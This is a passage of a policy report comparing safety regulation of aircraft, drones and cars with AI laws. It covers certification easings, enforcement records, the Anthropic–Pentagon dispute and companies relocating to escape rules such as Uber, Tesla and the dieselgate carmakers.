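Almost nobody entered the market at first. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found that by July 2020, nearly three years after the change, the FAA had approved no new airplane under it and was working on 11 applications. It had approved 11 modifications to existing airplanes. Industry representatives and FAA staff told GAO that approval could take longer than before.

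Companies still had to prove they had met each goal, and neither they nor the FAA knew how much proof was enough. One applicant waited two years for the FAA to accept its methods fully. Another had to produce ten times as much documentation as under the old rules. The FAA accepted a first set of ASTM standards in 2018 but did not decide on four later updates until September 2020. Some FAA staff went back to the old rules to check that an applicant's methods hadn't missed anything.

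The FAA told GAO in March 2025 that approval times had fallen and that it had not needed to write special conditions for any aircraft under the new rules. But so few of these aircraft were in service that it expected to wait "quite some time" before it could compare their safety with that of older designs.

One of them is the SkyCourier, the example in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Showing Compliance in an Amendment 64 World*. Textron, the large company that owns Cessna, makes this twin-engine cargo and passenger airplane. Flexible rules can favor such an incumbent because its engineers know what the FAA accepts as proof, while a newcomer may prefer a detailed checklist. The same could happen under AI laws that let each developer write its own safety framework. A small developer would have more freedom on paper but would need to work out what a regulator considers adequate.

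### MOSAIC

The third easing, Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC), expands the light-sport category. The FAA published it in July 2025. Pilots gained new privileges on 22 October 2025, and makers have been able to certify aircraft under the new limits since 24 July 2026.

The rule removes the weight limit and allows airplanes with up to four seats (DLA Piper, *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule*, 2025). It also allows helicopters, electric motors, turbine engines and retractable landing gear, and lets owners use some of the aircraft for paid aerial work. The main limit is now stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up. The maximum is 61 knots for airplanes and 45 for gliders (Holland & Knight, 2025). An airplane that stalls at a low speed can land slowly, and a slow crash is easier to survive. Crash energy rises with the square of speed,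 so hitting the ground at 61 knots involves 84% more energy per pound than at 45 knots, the old limit for light-sport airplanes.

The FAA dropped the weight limit partly for safety. Under the limit, makers produced "smallish, sometimes flimsy aircraft", and owners had trouble adding safety equipment, according to AVweb's *MOSAIC Expands Sport Pilot Privileges, LSA Criteria*. The agency also hopes that people who would otherwise choose an amateur-built aircraft will choose a light-sport one. If they do, the looser rule could reduce deaths even if the new light-sport aircraft are less safe than conventionally certified ones.

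It is too early to tell what effect MOSAIC has had. Makers have had its new certification rules for only four months, so there is no useful accident record, and a count of new companies would mean little. MOSAIC may even take customers from the small makers who entered the market after 2004. Sport pilots could previously fly only aircraft within the light-sport limits, but they can now fly many older certified airplanes, including most versions of the four-seat Cessna 172. AOPA counted more than 81,000 certified piston aircraft worth less than $40,000 each, and few companies can build a new airplane for close to that price.

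### Home-built drones and open-source software

The FAA's drone rules are a closer parallel to open AI development, because many hobbyists build drones from separate parts and run them on free, open-source software. Since 2023, a rule called Remote ID has required most drones in the United States to broadcast their identity, altitude and position, and the position of the pilot or takeoff point. The FAA didn't fully enforce the rule until March 2024. Drones of 250 grams or less are exempt if flown only for recreation.

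A company that sells finished drones must build in the broadcasting equipment and declare to the FAA that it works. The FAA exempts people who build a drone solely for education or recreation from this requirement. But whoever flies the drone must either attach a broadcast module, which costs roughly $50 to $300, and keep the drone in sight, or fly without one inside an area that the FAA has approved for a flying club or school.

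The burden still falls unevenly. A large manufacturer can add Remote ID to many drones with a software update, while a hobbyist has to buy a separate device, whose weight can matter on a small racing drone. The rule also requires makers to design equipment that is hard to tamper with, which is awkward for software that anyone may alter. ArduPilot, a project that publishes free flight software, responded by developing separate open-source code for a Remote ID module. Anyone can read that code, but a maker can lock a finished module so that it accepts only approved updates, while the rest of the drone's software stays open.

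Tyler Brennan and his Florida shop RaceDayQuads, which sells parts for racing drones, challenged the rule in court in 2021. They argued that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, in violation of the Fourth Amendment. They also objected to how the FAA wrote it, including the agency's private discussions with companies. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously rejected the challenge in July 2022. It held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone in the open air, or in their own location while they fly it. The judges left open the possibility of later challenges to how the government uses the data.

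The public did change the rule before it became final. The FAA's 2019 proposal would have required most drones to send their data over the internet as well, and would have given clubs only a year to apply for approved flying areas. The agency dropped both provisions after receiving more than 50,000 comments, many from hobbyists. This fits Stigler's observation that many small participants can gain influence when a decision becomes political.

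### What the easings bought

| Route | Entry | Accident record | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur-built aircraft | About 33,000 aircraft by 2011 | About 10% of the fleet and 21% of fatal accidents in 2011 | Amateurs do most of the work; no paying passengers; restricted test flights |
| Light-sport aircraft, 2004 | 126 new models in seven years | Fatal accident rate between those of experimental and conventionally certified aircraft | Two seats; usually 1,320 pounds; 120 knots |
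| Part 23 rewrite, 2017 | No new airplane approved by July 2020; very few in service by 2025 | Too few aircraft to judge | 19 passenger seats; 19,000 pounds |
| MOSAIC, 2025 | New certification rules in force since July 2026 | Too early to judge | Four seats for airplanes; 61-knot stall speed |

Many new makers entered the market when the FAA didn't require a type certificate, but hardly any did when it kept the requirement and rewrote the standards. This agrees with what Rogers found for medical devices. The loss of safety is clearest for amateur-built aircraft, at very roughly 30 extra fatal accidents a year. For light-sport aircraft the loss seems smaller, but the available figures are too weak to estimate it.

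The small number of seats probably limited harm the most. A crash in a two-seater can kill at most two people on board, and people on the ground rarely die in small-aircraft accidents. The restrictions on place and passengers also applied during test flights, when an amateur-built aircraft is most likely to fail. Most of the people at risk had chosen to fly in an aircraft they knew had met lighter requirements.

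The weight limit worked less well because it restricted the aircraft's design rather than the harm it could cause. Makers had to choose between adding safety equipment and staying in the category. A compute threshold could create a similar problem if the computation a developer uses for safety training counts toward the total.

Once an exempt AI developer publishes a model's weights, it can't limit who is exposed to the risk, as seat limits and test areas do for aircraft, and the people exposed may never have agreed to it. The aviation record therefore supports exempting AI models that can do little damage even when used carelessly or maliciously. It gives much less support to exempting a model just because its maker is small.

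## Enforcement records: who is investigated and fined

Exemptions determine which companies a safety rule covers, but officials still choose which of those companies to inspect, which to charge and how large a penalty to seek. Critics of AI rules expect those choices to disadvantage small or unpopular firms.

### How to test for selective enforcement

Suppose an agency fines a large company ten times in a year and a small one twice. If the large company broke the rules 100 times and the small one 10 times, the agency punished a tenth of the large company's violations and a fifth of the small company's, so it treated the small company more harshly despite fining it less often.

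Nobody knows how many violations go undetected, so researchers have to measure penalties against something they can count, such as flights, miles driven or accidents. They also need to know how often the agency inspected each company, because inspectors find more violations where they look more often. Even then, a company with more penalties per flight may simply break more rules.

NHTSA's crash reports show how counts can mislead. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance systems. In roughly the first ten months, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 driver assistance crashes and Honda reported 90, although Honda had about six million cars with driver assistance on US roads and Tesla about 830,000. Tesla therefore reported more than 20 times as many crashes per car as Honda. But Teslas send crash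 data to the company automatically, while Honda relied mostly on customer reports. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies. It loosened the reporting requirements in June 2025, so newer counts aren't comparable with older ones.

Incident reports under AI laws will probably have the same flaw. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and will have incidents to report. A developer that releases its model for download can't see what people do with the copies, so it may report almost nothing, however they are used.

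### NHTSA's penalties

NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* lists about 40 settlements on which companies made payments between fiscal years 2014 and 2024. Nearly half were for less than $1 million, and nine were with dealers that had sold or delivered recalled vehicles without repairing them. So NHTSA does pursue small businesses, though large ones pay nearly all the money.

| Company | Year agreed | Main violations | Total penalty | Cash due |
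|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merhow Industries (trailers) | 2015 | Missing reports | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Automotive Services Corporation (importer) | 2022 | Improper certificates, early sale of imported cars | $75,000 | $20,000 |
| C&M Trailers | 2017 | Noncompliant trailers, late recalls, missing reports | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Diono (child seats) | 2021 | Late recall, missing reports | $500,000 | $120,000 |
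| Spartan Motors (truck chassis) | 2015 | Late recalls, missing reports | $9 million | $1 million |
| Ferrari | 2014 | Missing reports | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| General Motors | 2014 | Late recall | $35 million | $35 million |
| BMW of North America | 2015 | Late recall, late notices to owners | $40 million | $10 million |
| Honda | 2014 | Unreported deaths and injuries | $70 million | $70 million |
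| Volvo Group (trucks) | 2023 | Late recalls, missing reports | $130 million | $65 million |
| Hyundai | 2020 | Late recalls, inaccurate reports | $140 million | $54 million |
| Takata (air bags) | 2015 | Late defect reports | $200 million | $70 million |

Companies often pay much less than the total penalty reported in the news. The rest is usually money that a company must spend on safety improvements or owes only if it breaks the agreement. Takata went bankrupt after two payments, and NHTSA has received only about $20 million of the company's $200 million penalty.

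Small firms received some of the largest discounts. C&M Trailers had to pay 9% of its total penalty, in four installments of $2,500, and Diono paid 24% over a year, while Hyundai owed 39% and Volvo half. But some large firms also received large discounts. BMW owed 25%, and Forest River, a large maker of recreational vehicles, owed $5 million of $35 million.

When NHTSA sets a penalty, federal law requires it to consider the size of the business and the economic harm the penalty could cause it, along with the severity of the risk and the number of vehicles involved. A 1996 law also requires federal agencies to have a policy of reducing penalties for small businesses and, in suitable cases, waiving them.

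The fairest comparison is between firms of different sizes that did similar things. Honda and Ferrari both failed to send NHTSA required reports about deaths, though Honda left out many more incidents. Honda's $70 million fine was about 0.06% of its annual revenue, and Ferrari's $3.5 million fine was about 0.1%. The fines were close to proportional to revenue, which doesn't suggest that NHTSA was especially harsh on the smaller company.

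The General Motors case suggests leniency toward a large company. GM waited years to recall cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the air bags, a defect that the company's compensation fund linked to 124 deaths. Its $35 million penalty was about 0.02% of its revenue. A year later Spartan Motors, with revenue of roughly $550 million, agreed to a penalty worth about 1.6% of revenue for late recalls and missing reports. Spartan had to pay only $1 million of that in cash, but as a share of revenue even this was about eight times GM's penalty.

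A cap on fines can explain the gap without favoritism. At the time, NHTSA could demand at most $35 million for a related series of violations, however large the company. GM also paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case over the same switches, which raised its total to about 0.6% of a year's revenue. Congress tripled NHTSA's cap to $105 million that year.

Penalties for large carmakers have grown a great deal. In 2004, GM paid $1 million over a late recall of 581,344 vehicles with faulty windshield wipers, or $1.72 per vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2005). In 2024, NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty against Ford for being slow to recall cars with defective rearview cameras. NHTSA announced a $525 million settlement with the truck maker Hino over falsified engine data, the largest involving the agency, though it also resolved claims by the Environmental Protection Agency and the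 customs service.

Settlement records leave out the companies NHTSA never pursued. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency's defect investigators lacked training and had overlooked evidence about the GM switch in their own files. A 2023 audit found that investigators often missed their own deadlines. Delays like these helped GM, a very large company, but the auditors blamed poor training and procedures rather than a wish to protect it.

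### New airlines and ValuJet

Aviation offers a better test, because GAO has compared enforcement with the number of flights. In May 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, an airline less than three years old, crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. In *Aviation Safety* (1996), GAO used records from 1990 through 1994 to compare airlines in their first five years with older ones. It classed airlines whose aircraft had more than 30 seats as large and the rest as commuter airlines.

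| Per 100,000 departures | New large airlines | Established large airlines | New commuter airlines | Established commuter airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Inspections (calculated from GAO's figures) | 4,900 | 1,500 | 880 | 930 |

The FAA took eight times as many enforcement actions per flight against new large airlines as against established ones. It also inspected the new airlines about three times as often, which accounts for part of the difference. It still took about two and a half times as many actions against them per inspection.

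That could mean inspectors were harsher on newcomers, or that newcomers broke more rules. Newcomers had more than twice as many incidents per flight, such as engine malfunctions and landing gear failures. Their accident rate was over four times as high, although it is based on only about four accidents. Ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for 74% of the enforcement actions, and eight had none. An agency with a general bias against newcomers would probably have spread its actions more evenly.

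Among commuter airlines, the FAA treated new and established companies almost alike, taking slightly fewer actions per incident against the new ones. Overall, GAO's figures are more consistent with the FAA responding to problems than with it punishing companies for being new.

The FAA treated ValuJet itself leniently. The airline grew from two aircraft to 47 in about two years. Through 1994 its incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, yet the FAA inspected it only about a third as often. In October 1994 inspectors found 35 violations. The airline had flown one aircraft with broken cargo door locks and another more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line. It paid $8,500 for those two violations, which were the most serious. Inspectors found 58 more violations in September 1995.

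Those violations did not cause the crash. The fire began in oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly. But an intensive review after the crash found maintenance failures throughout the company, and ValuJet agreed in June 1996 to stop flying. It resumed in September with a much smaller fleet.

An FAA review then recommended closer surveillance of every airline for at least its first five years. This singles out newcomers, but their higher incident rates justify it. GAO found that incidents at new airlines peaked after the first year, and FAA officials suggested that the airlines were adding aircraft faster than they could train staff and keep up with maintenance. An AI developer that gains users much faster than it adds safety staff might deserve more attention for the same reason.

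### How the FAA reduced its fines

FAA inspectors recommend penalties, managers review them, and agency lawyers decide the final amount. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) examined cases closed between fiscal years 1993 and 2003. Managers had recommended $334 million in fines, and the lawyers reduced the total to $162 million. They lowered the fine in 79% of cases and raised it in 5%.

| Recipient | Average recommended penalty | Average final penalty | Reduction |
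|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign airlines | $74,138 | $17,250 | 77% |
| Charter operators | $15,321 | $4,578 | 70% |
| Cargo airlines | $34,613 | $12,681 | 63% |
| Scheduled airlines | $41,750 | $17,240 | 59% |
| Repair stations | $7,555 | $3,380 | 55% |
| Commercial pilots | 75-day suspension | 48 days | 36% |
| Mechanics | 87-day suspension | 63 days | 28% |
| Private pilots | 81-day suspension | 68 days | 16% |

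Among companies, the reductions had little to do with size. Charter operators, which tend to be small, got larger reductions than scheduled airlines, and repair stations got slightly smaller ones. Individuals got smaller reductions than any group of companies. The FAA was also more likely to fine companies and more likely to suspend the certificates of individuals. A suspension can cost a self-employed pilot weeks of income, while an airline that pays a $17,000 fine can continue operating.

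These averages may be unreliable because the FAA's database did not record the type of violator in more than 21,000 of the 25,900 cases. They are also only roughly comparable, since a suspension is a different kind of penalty from a fine. FAA officials told GAO that they reduced penalties because violators had corrected the problem, faced economic hardship or produced new evidence, or because the agency wanted to avoid litigation. GAO could not verify this, since the database often omitted the reasons. GAO had recommended in 1998 that FAA lawyers explain the reductions to inspectors, and it later closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

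The maximum fines set by law favored small firms more clearly. During most of those years, a company that flew aircraft for pay could be fined up to $11,000 per general safety violation, while an individual or small business could be fined up to $1,100. Congress raised the maximum for larger companies to $25,000 in December 2003 and has raised it again since.

### A drone pilot and Boeing

On 17 October 2011, Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video. The FAA fined him $10,000. It had no specific rules for small drones, so it relied on a general rule against operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless" way.

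Pirker argued that the rule didn't apply to model aircraft, and an administrative law judge agreed in March 2014. The judge wrote that, on the FAA's reading, the rule could apply even to someone who threw a paper airplane. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed that decision in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). It held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, and sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly. He settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting guilt (Insurance Journal, 2015).

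The FAA alleged that Pirker flew through a tunnel with moving cars, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to jump out of the way. No hearing tested those claims. The board's answer to the paper airplane problem was that the FAA could choose not to bring charges against operators of model aircraft. A rule that covers nearly everyone and depends on the agency's restraint makes selective enforcement easy, whether or not it happened to Pirker. The FAA's first general rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016 and gave operators specific limits to follow.

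Boeing had far more influence over its own regulation. Its FAA-authorized employees did much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, including work on its flight controls. Small manufacturers can use outside FAA-authorized engineers, but few can afford a department of them. Delegation therefore gives large companies speed and control that newcomers lack.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, leading the agency to omit it from a report that guided pilot training.

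In January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution of Boeing in return for $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to Boeing's airline customers. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department stopped seeking a conviction. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new deal Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant.

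O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed, and in March the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the department had not violated their rights. The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026). Prosecutors charged only one individual, one of the two Boeing pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

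The criminal case is good evidence of leniency, although there is no small manufacturer to compare Boeing with, because none has killed so many people. The FAA's other actions were harsher than its fines. It grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion, and stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It returned part of that authority in 2025. However, the agency was slow to ground the MAX, doing so two days after China.

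The Pirker and Boeing cases are too different to show that regulators bully individuals and spare large companies. In the car and aviation industries, there is little sign that agencies pursued small firms more often than their conduct deserved, and the law often entitled those firms to lower penalties. Large firms gained more from caps on fines, delegated approval work and the ability to negotiate. Small firms' best-supported complaint is that the same order or suspension does them more damage, as it did at comma.ai.

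### AI companies

AI companies have faced few enforcement cases, and none of the best-known ones comes from a frontier safety law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. No fine under either law was publicly known by early December.

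The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could exceed a startup's entire revenue. This makes the threat greater for a small company, although a startup is unlikely to face the full amount because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

In the United States, the FTC has used its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices against both small and large AI companies. In September 2024 it announced cases against five small businesses over deceptive uses of AI. One was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC dropped its order against another, the writing tool Rytr, in December 2025. The facts of the case hadn't changed, but the new administration had told the FTC to review orders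 that might burden AI innovation.

The FTC's 2026 investigation concerns the largest developers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency has not published findings, so it is too early to judge whether the companies' conduct justifies its choice of targets.

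Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the strongest evidence of political targeting. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied the label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products.

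The department argued that a supplier that could restrict its own software might cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government was punishing the company for its views. Anthropic estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little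 sense if it truly feared sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

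OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal had similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, so the Pentagon may have had a real reason to prefer OpenAI's terms. That would explain why it chose a different supplier, but not why it also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order as well.

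The dispute supports the fear that officials will use vague powers against companies they dislike, but not the fear that they will pick on small developers, since Anthropic is one of the largest. The Pentagon also used procurement law, rather than a safety rule, to punish Anthropic for placing too many safety limits on its product. Officials have hardly begun to enforce AI safety laws, so it is still unknown whether they will enforce them any more fairly.

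## Relocation records: who moved to escape a rule

A company that dislikes one authority's rules can sometimes choose another authority. Car and aviation companies have done so by testing elsewhere, choosing who certifies their products, registering aircraft in another country and, rarely, moving the company itself. These options differ enormously in cost, though critics of regulation tend to describe them all as fleeing. Uber trucked its test cars out of California in a day. A carmaker that seeks approval in Luxembourg instead of Germany may only have to send its paperwork there.

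### Uber's test cars

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with employees in the front seats. Uber was a large company, with revenue of about $6.5 billion that year and a valuation of more than $60 billion.

California required a permit to test self-driving cars, even with a person at the wheel. The permit cost $150, and holders had to report crashes and publish how often a human had to take over. Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars couldn't drive without constant supervision. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona the next day. Arizona required no special permit, as Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*.

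Difficulty getting a permit can't explain the move, since the DMV said it could issue one in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber may have objected to the public reports, or to conceding that the rule applied to it. Uber also already had operations in Arizona and declined to say whether it had planned to test there anyway (Fortune, 2016).

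Uber never stopped selling rides in California, and it got the permit in March 2017, less than three months after moving its test cars out of the state. But it kept a large test fleet in Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

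The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Uber had planned to put two people in the front of each car in San Francisco, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016), but by the time of the crash it was using one person per car.

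Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the investigators also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. California's permit might not have saved Herzberg, because Uber held one by then and getting it had not forced the company to fix these failings. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB asks Arizona and other states to require a detailed application before testing, which goes beyond the registration Arizona had relied on.

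Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber in 2016 but suspended its testing eight days after the crash. The company closed its Arizona test program in May 2018 and sold its self-driving unit less than three years later.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla, which has annual revenue of about $95 billion, launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. California would have required separate permits to test without a driver, to offer the cars to the public and to charge for rides. Under a 2017 Texas law, a driverless car needed little more than insurance, a data recorder and the ability to obey traffic laws, and cities couldn't add their own rules.

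Texas's lighter rules probably influenced Tesla's decision to launch first in Austin, but the company also has its headquarters and a factory there. Tesla stayed in California too, and a month later it started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a human driver in each car using the company's driver assistance software.

Texas tightened its rules days before the Austin launch, when Governor Greg Abbott signed a law requiring companies to get state authorization before they carry passengers or goods without a driver. The law also lets the state suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. Arizona had already tightened its rules through a governor's order in 2018 and a statute in 2021.

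Tesla also remained subject to federal law after choosing Texas. In September 2026 Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating the company's Cybercab in Austin. The Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and the dispute is over federal safety standards from which Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had obtained an exemption.

### Delivery drones

American drone companies had a better reason to go abroad, because until August 2016 the FAA had no general rule for commercial drones and a company needed individual permission even to test outdoors. Amazon announced its delivery project in 2013. The FAA approved one of its prototypes in March 2015, but Amazon had already stopped testing that design. Amazon's head of public policy told a Senate committee that no other country had made the company wait more than a month or two.

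Amazon tested in British Columbia, just across the border from Washington State, and then in England, where it made its first delivery to a customer near Cambridge in December 2016. Google had started earlier, flying small packages to farmers in Queensland, Australia, in 2014. Its drone project later became Wing, a separate company under the same parent, and opened a regular delivery service in Canberra in 2019. Of these two movers, Amazon had revenue of $107 billion in 2015 and Google had revenue of $66 billion in 2014.

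Zipline was a small developer. The California startup had raised only around $40 million by the end of 2016, when it began flying blood to rural hospitals in Rwanda. The FAA's rules would have prevented a similar service in the United States, but Rwanda, unlike the US, also had a government willing to pay for the deliveries and many hospitals that were hours by road from the blood bank. Zipline might well have started there even if the FAA had allowed the service at home.

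The FAA then made it possible, in stages, for companies to return to the United States. Part 107, the general 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds, normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which makes a delivery network impractical. To fly farther while carrying other people's goods for pay, companies turned to Part 135, the rules for charter and small commuter airlines. They needed exemptions from requirements that made no sense without a pilot on board, such as carrying the flight manual in the aircraft.

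The first four drone companies to get a Part 135 certificate were Wing and UPS in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Zipline in 2022. None of them was small by then. Investors had valued even Zipline at $2.75 billion in 2021. This fits the claim that requiring approval before operation favors well-funded companies. A smaller company could share the cost, as the Israeli startup Flytrex did by working with a US charter operator that obtained its own certificate.

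In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most individual waivers with standing rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. A delivery company with up to 100 active drones would need only a permit, while one with more would need a certificate and face closer supervision. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards, much as makers of light-sport aircraft do.

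Amazon, Wing and Zipline all now deliver by drone in the United States. The countries that let them start early kept less of the business than they might have hoped. Amazon cut a large part of its British drone staff in 2021 and opened its first commercial services in California and Texas the following year. Wing left Canberra in 2023, though it continued elsewhere in Australia. Zipline stayed in Rwanda because the country was a customer as well as a test site.

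The drone rules are the clearest case here of regulation delaying an industry at home. Companies moved tests abroad within months, and regular US delivery beyond the pilot's sight began years after it was technically possible. But the companies kept their headquarters and most of their engineers in the United States, so the country mainly lost test flights and early customers rather than the industry itself.

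### Carmakers and the diesel scandal

A carmaker can seek EU type approval from any national authority, and the approval is valid in every member state. There were 28 authorities before Britain left. The carmaker can also get the brakes approved in one country, the emissions in a second and the whole car in a third.

After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its diesel cars contained software to cheat emissions tests, a committee of the European Parliament questioned approval authorities and carmakers. *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that BMW took some models to Ireland for emissions approval and to Germany for approval of the whole vehicle. Mazda used Luxembourg for emissions and Britain for the whole car. Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities of its own and could check three and a half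 test reports an hour.

A company that chose Ireland or Luxembourg may have wanted a faster or cheaper examiner rather than a lenient one. The best evidence that leniency mattered came from UTAC, a French company that carmakers pay to test their cars for approval. It told the committee that it would have no customers left if it checked how cars behaved on the road.

Splitting the approvals also left nobody clearly responsible. Transport & Environment describes what happened when tests suggested that the Opel Zafira polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Germany had approved its emissions, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved the whole car. Only RDW could order a recall, but it said that Germany would have to report the problem first. Germany showed little willingness to question its own approval of a German brand.

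Jurisdiction shopping explains only part of the scandal, though, because a carmaker with a lenient authority at home doesn't need to look for one abroad. Germany approved many of Volkswagen's rigged diesels, so the company's home authority missed the fraud without any competition from foreign authorities. Italy's authority defended Fiat after German officials alleged that some of the company's cars reduced their emission controls after 22 minutes of driving. The official laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes.

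A single regulator can also be fooled. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves new cars' emissions nationwide, certified Volkswagen's diesels for years before independent researchers measured their emissions on the road. The US and the EU differed more in the penalties that followed. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that Volkswagen agreed to a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine in the United States. No EU country had penalized any carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules, although some had fined Volkswagen under other laws.

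Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the EU's industry commissioner, told the European Parliament (2018) that the approval authorities "took their enforcement responsibilities very lightly". The reform under debate became law that year, and most of it has applied since September 2020. Carmakers can still choose their approval authority, but the European Commission can now review each authority's work, test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. National governments must also test cars already on the market.

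Changing the emissions test worked sooner. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Diesel cars built to the two previous standards had emitted averages of about 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer on the road. The European Court of Auditors noted that by November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the road test, with a limit of 168 milligrams per kilometer. Makers can still design a car to suit the test, which doesn't cover very cold weather or aggressive driving. But much of the improvement came before the Commission gained its new powers. Carmakers gain less from seeking out a lenient authority when every authority must apply the same demanding test.

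### Tesla and the Dutch authority

Tesla used the same freedom to bring its supervised self-driving software to Europe. EU rules allowed hands-free driving only on highways, so the company applied for an exemption for new technology. Under this procedure, one national authority must find the product at least as safe as the existing rules require and then propose it to the rest of the EU. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, the Dutch authority RDW gave its provisional approval on 10 April 2026.

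Tesla had an ordinary reason to choose RDW, because its European headquarters is in Amsterdam and RDW had approved its cars for years. There is no proof that RDW was the most lenient authority available. RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. Ford already had an approval under the same exemption for BlueCruise, a hands-free highway system.

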